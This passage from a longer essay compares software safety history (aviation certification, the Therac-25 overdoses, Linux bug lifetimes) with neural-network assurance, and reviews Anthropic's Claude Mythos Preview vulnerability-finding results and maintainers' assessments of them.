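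Software has also prevented crashes. Half of all aviation deaths used to occur when disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into the ground or a mountain. Warning systems that depend on software have largely eliminated these accidents.

In 2011, Rushby wrote that nobody had yet ascribed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Essentially all the known failures of flight software came from faulty requirements, and none from programming errors. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the MCAS software that pushed the noses down also broadly met its requirements. So the certification process seems very good at making programs match their requirements, but less good at finding out whether the requirements are right.

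### Faults found in service

Some latent faults get through certification. In 2015 the FAA issued a directive about the Boeing 787's generator control units, which manage the generators that supply the aircraft's electricity. A counter in their software overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then shut its generator down. If the four main units had started at the same time, they would shut down all four generators at once, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, possibly in flight. The FAA told airlines to switch the power off and on at regular intervals until Boeing had corrected the software.

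The failure at 248 days was probably caused by a counter overflowing. A common type of counter has a maximum value of 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, which it reaches after 248.6 days if it counts hundredths of a second. Any shorter test would have missed the fault, however many copies the testers ran. Having four units didn't help because they all had the same counter. But someone reading the code could have found the fault by calculating how long the counter would last.

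Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, suddenly pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean on 7 October 2008. More than 100 people were hurt, 12 seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the dives to false readings of the angle at which the wing met the air. When a reading from one of the three units measuring this angle jumped away from the others, the flight-control computers ignored it and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. One faulty unit happened to produce a second false reading just as the 1.2 seconds ended, and the computers accepted it.

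The designers had foreseen false readings, but not that pattern. The bureau knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. One event in 28 million hours is within the limit for hazardous failures, though far outside the limit for catastrophic ones.

A Boeing 777 had a related problem off Western Australia in 2005. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* attributes it to a software error that let the aircraft use data from an accelerometer that had already failed. The testers hadn't considered every possible combination of inputs.

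In October 2025, an A320 flown by JetBlue dropped without a command from its pilots, and at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the flight-control computers, and on 28 November it called for urgent changes to about 6,000 aircraft. For most of them, airlines only had to reinstall the previous version of the software, which took a few hours. Online services also reinstall earlier versions to fix faults, but the airlines had to ground their aircraft to do it. The newer version had evidently passed certification although it was more vulnerable than the one it replaced.

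### Why the process works

Level A in DO-178B has only one more objective than Level B, plus stricter rules on independence, but its maximum allowed failure rate is a hundred times lower. The objectives are about whether the software is correct, not how often it fails. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should justify belief in a lower failure rate.

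His answer, which draws on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, is that people should ask how likely the software is to be perfect. Perfect software never causes a safety failure, however long people use it. Measured against what the requirements should have been, then:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect and use testing to show that its probability of failure is below about one in a thousand. Aircraft certifiers instead assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely on the development process to make imperfection very unlikely.

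Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a system that has survived a given time has only a 50 percent chance of surviving as long again. Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, applies that calculation to the Airbus A320 family, using 100 million hours without a catastrophic failure. By the same formula, those hours alone give only about a 9 percent chance of another billion without one. The odds improve if engineers already had good reason to think the software might contain no dangerous fault, because the clean record then makes it much easier to believe that there is none.

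Rushby doesn't think the process makes imperfection anywhere near as unlikely as one in a billion. Judging by the incidents, he estimates that recent aircraft software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. He suggests that system testing and test flights may keep the second factor below one in a thousand. The process would then have to supply only the rest, a chance of imperfection of roughly one in ten thousand. (He says himself that he is cutting a lot of corners.)

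Nobody has established how much DO-178 has contributed to the safety record of avionics software. Other factors may have contributed too. The industry investigates its accidents thoroughly and learns from them. New aircraft resemble old ones, and major changes come ten or twenty years apart. A few experienced companies have written most of the software, though Rushby worried in 2011 that they were outsourcing it to firms without the same safety culture. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether such standards work, "or even what that means".

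*Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, was also sceptical that following a rigorous process shows software to be dependable, though it considered such a process necessary. It recommended that developers state exactly what they claim about a system and support those claims with evidence about the system itself.

Holloway and Graydon later tried to write out the argument implicit in DO-178C. In many places, neither the standard nor its companion document explained why meeting a set of objectives was enough. For instance, requirements must be accurate, but the standard doesn't define accuracy.

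Aviation has an excellent record, and experts can't fully explain why its certification process works so well. That record doesn't show that neural networks can be safe without being understood, because the process consists largely of making people understand each part of the software and write that understanding down. Many of the failures came from interactions and conditions that the requirements hadn't covered and people hadn't understood.

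Uncertainty about which parts of the certification process matter also makes the precedent harder to apply to neural networks. Nobody can trace a network's weights to low-level requirements, so much of what Level A demands has no counterpart. If engineers knew that only the test flights and accident investigations mattered, they could justify dropping the rest. As it is, they can't tell how much safety they would lose by doing so.

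### Standards for machine-learned components

Regulators are trying to decide what should replace those requirements. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. Its "learning assurance" applies some of the discipline of conventional software certification to data. Developers have to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the model on separate data. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal rules.

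SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have worked on a joint process standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, which was still a draft in 2025. The drafts concentrate on machine-learning models whose training ends before they enter service, so that the model in the aircraft is the same one that was tested.

These procedures can show that developers chose and used their data carefully, but not why a model gave a particular answer or that it will give the right one in a situation missing from the data. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby describe a stricter tradition in safety engineering that holds that nobody can assure the accuracy of a machine-learned perception system. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object to the growing focus on "safe AI" and urge engineers to work on "safe use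 of AI" instead.

One way to do this is to put a simple monitor outside the network. If the network breaks a safety rule, the monitor raises an alarm and other systems ignore the network's output. Rushby had already recommended monitors for ordinary aircraft software with faulty requirements. Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and engineers put the chance that the monitor has any relevant flaw at one in 10,000. Dangerous commands should then get through at a rate of no more than 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, or once in 100 million hours.

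These numbers can be multiplied because one of them is the chance that the monitor is imperfect. A perfect monitor will catch every dangerous command, including on the inputs that are hardest for the network. Multiplying failure rates was a mistake in N-version programming because the programs tended to fail on the same inputs.

The result still falls short of the aviation target by a factor of ten, and a monitor that raises false alarms can create new hazards. The monitor also has to be simple enough that people have good reason to believe it is perfect, and it can only enforce a rule that somebody can state. A monitor can easily block a command to raise the spoilers at 30,000 feet. But if a network classifies a runway as clear from a camera image, the monitor needs some other way to detect a truck on it.

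## Therac-25 and faults once hidden by hardware interlocks

A monitor outside a neural network works like an interlock, because it can block a dangerous action whatever the network outputs. In the early 1980s, the maker of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, replaced many of its hardware interlocks with software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. There was never an official investigation, but *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, letters and government files.

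Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had earlier worked with a French firm on the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both were older designs with a computer added for convenience. They could run without it, and they kept their own electrical and mechanical interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. Since the software could monitor the hardware, the company decided not to duplicate all of the old safeguards.

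### Two beams from one machine

The Therac-25 produced a beam of electrons. It treated tumours near the skin with the electrons directly, using magnets to sweep the beam back and forth and spread it out. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target, which gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter made the X-ray beam even. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much electron current as electron treatment. If the machine used that current without the target and filter in place, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

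A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. In its third position, a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall, and the beam was supposed to stay off. Moving the turntable was dangerous, and the same program both moved it and checked its position by reading three switches.

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a rad being a unit of absorbed radiation. These are the six overdoses, with later estimates of the dose:

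| Date | Place | Dose in rads | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would otherwise have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Needed surgery; survived with minor disability |
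| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications after five months |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April |

### Eight seconds at Tyler

On 21 March 1986, the operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, who had become a fast typist, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. It was an easy mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return until the cursor was back at the bottom of the screen. The screen showed that the machine was ready, and she turned on the beam.

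The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. The screen showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused. She could neither see nor hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He had felt as if somebody had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him.

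The program consisted of several tasks that ran at the same time and shared some memory. From AECL's description, Leveson and Turner reconstructed what they did:

1. When the operator first reached the bottom of the screen, the keyboard task recorded that she had finished entering data. It had already stored the mode, X-ray, in the shared memory.
2. The data-entry task read the mode, looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam. This took about eight seconds.
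3. During those eight seconds, the operator changed the mode to electron and returned to the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stored the new mode.
4. Another task read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The routine that set the magnets was supposed to watch for edits. But it did so only while a certain flag was on, and the program turned the flag off after the first magnet instead of the last. The routine missed the change.
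6. The data-entry task found the record that data entry was complete and let the treatment go ahead with the X-ray settings.

The turntable was set for electrons while the beam was set for X-rays, and the program appears not to have checked whether the two matched. The beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the instruments measuring the dose, so the screen showed an underdose instead of a large overdose.

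This was a race condition, like the AWS outage of 2025. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine after the first Tyler accident but couldn't reproduce the error, and they suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An independent firm found no electrical fault, and the centre began using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the machine overdosed another patient.

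This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, sat down with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They repeated it until Malfunction 54 came back, and found that it depended on how fast they typed. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce the error until Hager told him to type faster. Hager didn't need to know the program to find what triggered the overdose, but explaining and correcting the fault took somebody who could read the code.

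### A check that the program sometimes skipped

The last overdose had a different cause. At Yakima in January 1987, the operator used the turntable's third position to line up the patient, then gave the "set" command to return the turntable to the treatment position.

The program ran a set-up routine several hundred times while it waited for everything to be ready. Each pass added 1 to a variable. If the variable was not zero, another task checked the turntable's position. But the variable occupied a single byte, which can hold only numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 brought it back to 0, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass.

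The operator gave the command at exactly that moment, according to Leveson and Turner. The beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path. No instrument was in position to measure the dose, so the console showed none. The operator pressed "P" and gave the patient, who had been prescribed 86 rads, a second burst.

AECL made a simple repair, changing the program to set the variable to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding 1. (The counter in the Boeing 787's generators also overflowed, but after 248 days.) The Therac-25 fault was in the safeguard itself, which was also software.

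One person wrote the Therac-25's program, over several years, for a computer with 32K of memory. The system was small enough to understand, but too few people understood it. AECL produced very little documentation of the software, and the programmer left in 1986. When lawyers later questioned AECL's employees, none of them could describe the programmer's education or experience. The case is therefore more useful as evidence of what happens when a company removes the safeguards outside a program it doesn't understand well. It is weak evidence about whether people can manage without understanding a very large system.

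### Blown fuses in Chicago

The physicist Frank Borger worked at a radiotherapy centre at the University of Chicago, where students learned on a Therac-20. Ever since the centre acquired the machine, it had blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week. Then the trouble would disappear for months.

After hearing about the Tyler accidents, Borger spent two months working out whether the Therac-20 could fail in the same way. He realised that new students made all sorts of typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses. The Therac-20 had the same editing bug. AECL had borrowed routines from the Therac-20 for the Therac-25's software, although the company's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know this.

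On the Therac-20, the bug was only a nuisance because separate circuits monitored the electron beam and prevented it from turning on in a dangerous state. The machine's clean record was partly due to those circuits, so it wasn't evidence that the code was safe.

If a circuit stops all but one in 10,000 of a program's dangerous commands, removing it makes injuries 10,000 times as common, even if the code stays the same. Nobody could have seen this danger in advance by counting injuries, but somebody who counted blown fuses and asked why they were blowing might have.

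The Therac-25 also had a good record at first. In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to *Safeware*, Leveson calls its software highly reliable because it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. She thinks AECL mistook this reliability for safety. Even 30,000 treatments without an overdose would be consistent with an overdose rate of one in 10,000, which would be acceptable if the fault only blew fuses, but not if it gave patients fatal doses.

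Reusing the software also moved its faults to a machine that had no hardware interlocks to block them. Leveson and Turner write that "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software, though engineers often assume that heavy use makes old code safer.

### One in a hundred billion

In March 1983, more than two years before the first overdose, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree. A fault tree starts from something dangerous, such as a beam of the wrong energy, and works back to everything that could cause it. Engineers then estimate the probability of each cause and combine the estimates.

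AECL left programming errors out of the fault tree because, it said, extensive testing had reduced them. It included computer failures, but apparently only those caused by broken hardware or random disturbances. It gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the first by testing would take about 300 billion trials without a failure. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

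AECL was just as confident after the accidents began. The physicist at Marietta asked the company whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later its engineers told him that this was impossible. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but couldn't reproduce the failure. It modified the switches and claimed to have improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude".

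When the hospital in Yakima reported its first suspected overdose, AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 couldn't have caused the injury, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had dismissed the possibility of an overdose partly because AECL had claimed that its modifications made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude. A month after AECL's reply, one of its engineers reportedly told the staff at Tyler that the machine could not overdose a patient.

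Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, looks back on thirty years of accidents involving software. In every accident she had investigated or read about, somebody had used a calculated probability to persuade decision-makers that it couldn't happen. She adds that people often went on believing the number afterward. She looked only at accidents, though, so we can't tell from her account how often such calculations are right.

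She prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and excludes probabilities about the future. Before the programme, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 18 in the programme's first 54 years, but it lost none of the submarines that the programme covered. The programme evidently worked, though it is hard to know how much the rule about probabilities contributed.

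### Repairing the machine

AECL first responded to the Tyler fault by writing to hospitals and telling them to take the cap off the cursor-up key and tape its switch open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter didn't describe the defect or its dangers. AECL then planned to correct the editing bug and add a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software.

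The second Yakima overdose happened before the hospitals received these changes. AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the changes would have prevented the overdose. If he was right, the new limit on pulses was probably the change that would have worked, because the editing bug had nothing to do with the counter. The limit's designers didn't need to know about the counter, only that no pulse should ever be that strong.

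By February 1987, the FDA had learned of at least two more faults. One could turn on the beam when an operator was only trying to correct an entry. The other could replace a very low dose with a different one without alerting the operator. An FDA official wrote that he wasn't convinced there were no others. The agency demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable, and AECL had to advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment until August.

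AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. He found no path through it that would make the machine spread the beam wrongly or select the wrong energy. But the code for these functions was complex and his time was limited, so the inspection couldn't give high confidence in them. For both functions, AECL added interlocks that worked without the computer. The final report described the code for some other functions as straightforward and recommended no more hardware for them. Leveson and Turner found this hard to accept because of how the software's tasks interacted.

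This is fairly good evidence for people who see software as a precedent for neural networks. Even with a small program and the full source code, inspection alone wasn't enough, so AECL used circuits to guard against faults that nobody could rule out. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote afterwards that the agency couldn't be certain that anyone had found all the software problems, but he was confident that the new hardware and software safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

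The Therac-25 case is also evidence against relying on repair alone. The bugs AECL fixed were real, but there were others, and Leveson and Turner conclude that "there will always be another bug".

By Leveson's account, industry has only partly learned this lesson. In 2017 she found that designers of medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons still often replaced hardware safeguards with software. Where they kept the hardware, software often controlled it. Radiotherapy overdoses have also continued.

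### What an interlock needs

The designers of an interlock have to know which state is dangerous. After the Hamilton accident, an independent consultant recommended a separate sensor to verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator also asked for one in November 1985, but AECL didn't install it at the time. If such a sensor had been connected to an automatic cut-off, it would probably have prevented the last Yakima overdose, when the turntable was in a position where the beam should never have been on. But it probably would not have prevented either Tyler overdose, because the turntable was in a permitted position and the danger came from combining that position with the X-ray current.

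The interlock's sensor must also work in the dangerous state. The Therac-25's instruments showed a tiny dose when the real one was enormous. Relying on a single sensor carries a similar risk. In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the MCAS software pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The interlock must also be fast. The original Therac-25 shut down only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, and a patient could receive a massive overdose in that time.

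There must also be a safe state to return to. Turning off a radiotherapy beam delays treatment, which is usually harmless, but switching off an aircraft in mid-air doesn't make it safe.

People must also take the interlock seriously. One clinic had an average of 40 dose-rate warnings on some days, and operators grew used to pressing "P" to proceed. The operator at Tyler learned in training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. The Canadian regulator wanted these faults to force a full reset, but AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

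Even a good interlock can only enforce a limit that somebody has chosen. Some hospitals complained of problems that made the Therac-25 give 10 to 30 percent less radiation than prescribed. A circuit that stops strong pulses will never detect an underdose, which may let a tumour survive. To catch one, the hospital needs to measure the dose accurately and compare it with the prescription. Leveson thinks nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. Engineers who overlook a danger when writing the requirements may well overlook it again when designing the interlock.

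## Latent vulnerabilities and attackers who search for them

The Therac-25 injured people by accident, but once the operator at Tyler and the hospital's physicist searched for the fatal fault, they could reproduce it by typing fast enough. Attackers search for faults in the same way, and they choose when to exploit the ones they find.

An attacker who finds a rare fault can trigger it at will. Suppose a server crashes if it receives a particular message, and ordinary customers send that message to any given server about once in ten thousand years. A company with 100 servers would expect one crash a century and could reasonably leave the fault unfixed. But an attacker who works out the message can send it to all 100 servers in an afternoon, and again each time they restart. The ten-thousand-year estimate is based on how customers behave, so it can't be used to predict how long an attacker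 would take to find the fault.

As Ed Adams's figures for IBM products suggest, software with many faults can work well partly because most of them are so rare in ordinary use. An attacker doesn't have to wait for a rare fault to surface. (Only some faults are vulnerabilities, though, since many do nothing that would help an attacker.)

In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham distinguished guarding against accidents from guarding against an enemy. They called the first programming Murphy's computer, on which anything that can go wrong eventually will, and the second programming Satan's computer, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They were writing about cryptographic protocols, the messages computers exchange to prove their identity over a network that an enemy may control.

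These protocols can be short. In 1978, Needham and Michael Schroeder published one with a core of three messages, and anybody in the field could follow every step. In 1995, Gavin Lowe showed that a dishonest participant could use it to impersonate somebody else. The fault had gone unnoticed for 17 years, so the size of systems like Linux can't be the only reason faults stay hidden.

### How long faults stay hidden

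Linux developers who fix a bug often add a "Fixes" tag naming the change that introduced it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used these tags to calculate how long 125,183 bugs had lasted. The average was 2.1 years and the median 0.7 years. About 13.5 percent lasted at least five years, and 4.2 percent lasted at least ten. The oldest was in the kernel for 20.7 years.

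Race conditions lasted 5.1 years on average, more than twice as long as bugs in general. A slow memory leak in the networking code, which a developer introduced in 2006 while fixing something else, lasted 19 years. Reproducing it took about 20 minutes of running one particular test repeatedly, which apparently nobody did during that time.

Qu (2026), in *Who Writes the Bugs?*, also compared bugs by who fixed them. Bugs fixed by their own author had lasted 0.88 years on average, while bugs fixed by someone else had lasted 2.59 years. Naur would have expected this, since he thought a program's authors understand it in a way that newcomers can't get from the text. But this is only a correlation. Authors are more likely to be working on code they wrote recently, and by the time anyone finds a ten-year-old bug, its author may have left.

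Many of these bugs probably aren't vulnerabilities, although Qu calls them all that. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) found that confirmed vulnerabilities in several large open-source projects stayed in the code for about four years on average. The average was about two years in Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. As the code aged, the vulnerabilities that developers fixed also tended to be older.

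### The faults missing from the count

Studies like these can only count faults that somebody has found. Suppose programmers introduce 100 bugs in 2022. Fifty turn up after six months, and the other fifty after ten years. Somebody who studies them in 2026 will see only the first fifty and report an average lifetime of six months, when the true average is more than five years.

For this reason, recent code looks better than it is. Qu's figures show the pattern:

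| Year introduced | Average lifetime | Bugs found so far | Found within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9.9 years | 1,033 | 0% |
| 2014 | 3.9 years | 3,991 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1.7 years | 11,334 | 54% |
| 2022 | 0.8 years | 11,090 | 69% |

Qu warns that a bug from 2022 can't yet have lasted ten years, and considers the last column a fairer comparison. It is fairer, but its percentages are also based only on the bugs found so far. In the invented example, the figure would be 100 percent in 2026, although only half of the bugs were found within a year.

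The zero for 2010 is also hard to believe. Developers probably weren't using the tag much yet, so the bugs they fixed quickly left no record in Qu's data. (Even over the whole period, only about 28 percent of fixes have the tag.) If so, some of the apparent improvement comes from better record-keeping, though some may well be real, since syzbot and similar tools now find many bugs soon after developers introduce them.

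### What a CVE counts

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. People often judge how insecure a program is by counting its entries, known as CVEs, but this works badly for Linux. The kernel's developers took over assigning its CVEs in February 2024. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn’t, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers then issued about ten times as many as other organisations had before. The study counts 6,464 CVEs.

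A small team reviews the fixes in each stable Linux release and assigns a CVE to any that corrects a weakness or an unexpected result. The same kernel runs in refrigerators and data centers, so the team can't know which bugs will matter to whom and doesn't try to rate their severity. Many of these CVEs therefore describe bugs that no attacker could use on a typical machine, and the tenfold rise in their number doesn't reflect a tenfold drop in security.

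Przymus and colleagues also found that severity scores had almost no relationship to how quickly developers fixed a CVE. The age of the kernel version mattered more. Newer versions got fixes sooner, and some CVEs remained unresolved in older ones. This helps attackers, who can study a fix in the newest version to find what is still wrong in older ones that haven't been fixed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

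On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they tested it. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a fault might be, and ran the program to check. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those most likely to contain faults.

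The oldest vulnerability they reported was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. It was 27 years old and would have let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Normal traffic doesn't create the conditions that trigger it, so decades of use didn't reveal it. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

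The model also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic says the developers of both programs have since fixed these faults.

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before other people had similar tools. Some of the best evidence from outside Anthropic comes from one of them, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had identified. An earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148.

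Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May, it had found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent deserved a high or critical rating.

In April, the security experts Bruce Schneier and David Lie compared the announcement to a highlight reel in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, because Anthropic hadn't published how often the model's unfiltered reports were wrong. They also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, publicly available models. Aisle's result makes Mythos Preview look less special, but the faults still existed, and the result suggests that attackers could have found some of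 them without Mythos Preview.

The model also seems to overrate the severity of its findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ratings that the model and the software's maintainers gave to the same findings. The model rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

### Forty-five reports about curl

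The number of vulnerabilities found in a program can depend heavily on who judges the reports. In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends reports directly to the maintainers of open-source projects that sign up. On 5 November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives their verdicts. They judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs at all. The last report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

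Of the 45 reports, 41 identified real problems, but only five identified vulnerabilities. The Linux team might well have given CVEs to many of the other 36, but the curl team has been raising its threshold. It now treats some unlikely problems as ordinary bugs that it might once have counted as vulnerabilities.

Stenberg also notes that AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into, which he thinks often makes them less important. Ranking problems this way is sensible for a maintainer with limited time, but it is a weaker measure of security, because an attacker might be the first person to run into one.

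Other maintainers are happier. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said Anthropic's reports were at least as good as those from people, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). In a separate check of 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner, testers judged only one invalid, although 11 duplicated known issues or other findings.

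### Finding faults faster than people can fix them

Maintainers had patched few of the vulnerabilities by late May. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes figures from 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

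By 2 November, the number of suspected vulnerabilities had risen to 37,966. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in September. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. In September, Garrity found that Anthropic claimed 421 patches on its dashboard when the ledger had 202. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic. Even so, maintainers appear to have fixed only a small fraction of the suspected vulnerabilities.

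Checking is slow too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by October people at Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected vulnerabilities. OSS Scanner avoids this delay by leaving the checking to the maintainers, who also have to do much of the repair. Stenberg found some of the suggested patches almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix. Two weeks after the email arrived, 11 of the reported bugs were still pending.

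Companies can patch their own code faster. Anthropic reports that customers of another of its security tools used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to coordinate with volunteers.

VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 CVEs. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the rest were harmless, since developers may have fixed many of them before any attacker knew about them.

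### Whether the faults can run out

Use and review don't make software secure. OpenBSD's programmers were unusually careful and people could read the code, yet a serious fault survived 27 years of use. Software that received less attention presumably contains serious faults too. People who read the software record as a warning can fairly add that nobody has ever been able to review a neural network in this way.

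The other conclusion is that automated search may remove faults faster than programmers add them. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, says that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla hadn't seen any defect that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If that is right, the faults stayed hidden because skilled people had too little time to look for them, and AI can now do much of that looking. In Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Schneier agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

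Which conclusion is right depends heavily on how many faults there are. Suppose a program has N faults, and an hour of searching finds any given one with a small probability r. After E hours, if people repair each fault as they find it, the expected number of new finds per hour is

N × r × e^(−rE)

Two programs with very different numbers of faults can look the same to searchers at first. For example, one program might have a million faults, each with a one in a billion chance of turning up in any hour, and another might have 100 faults, each with a one in 100,000 chance. At first, searchers will find one fault per 1,000 hours in either program. After 100,000 hours, they will have found about 100 faults in the first program and will still be finding one per 1,000 hours. In the second, they will have found about 63, and the next will take around 2,700 hours.

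Searching harder helps defenders much less in the first program. If they search for ten million hours, they will find about 10,000 faults, or one percent of the total. An attacker who searches for 1,000 hours can expect to find one fault, and there is a 99 percent chance that the defenders have missed it. Anderson made this argument in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). In the second program, defenders who searched for ten million hours would almost certainly leave the attacker nothing to find.

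The most useful evidence would therefore come from repeating the same kind of search as people repair what it finds, and counting the finds per unit of effort. The jump from 22 vulnerabilities to 271 in Firefox doesn't provide this, because the second search used a better model. A better model raises r, so the number of finds can go up even while the number of faults goes down. The thousand runs on OpenBSD are a better starting point. If somebody repaired everything they found and then spent another $20,000 on the same model, finding several dozen more vulnerabilities would suggest that many still remained. Finding only two or three would suggest that this model had found most of what it could, though a stronger model might still find more.

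The results from curl are mixed. Garrity recounts that Mythos Preview's first search, in the spring of 2026, led to five reports, one of which was a vulnerability. Other people then joined the search, and curl's developers soon fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. One was 25 years old, and four were of medium severity. The search in November found only five, all of low severity. Perhaps the more serious faults in curl are running out, but the higher threshold makes the numbers hard to compare.

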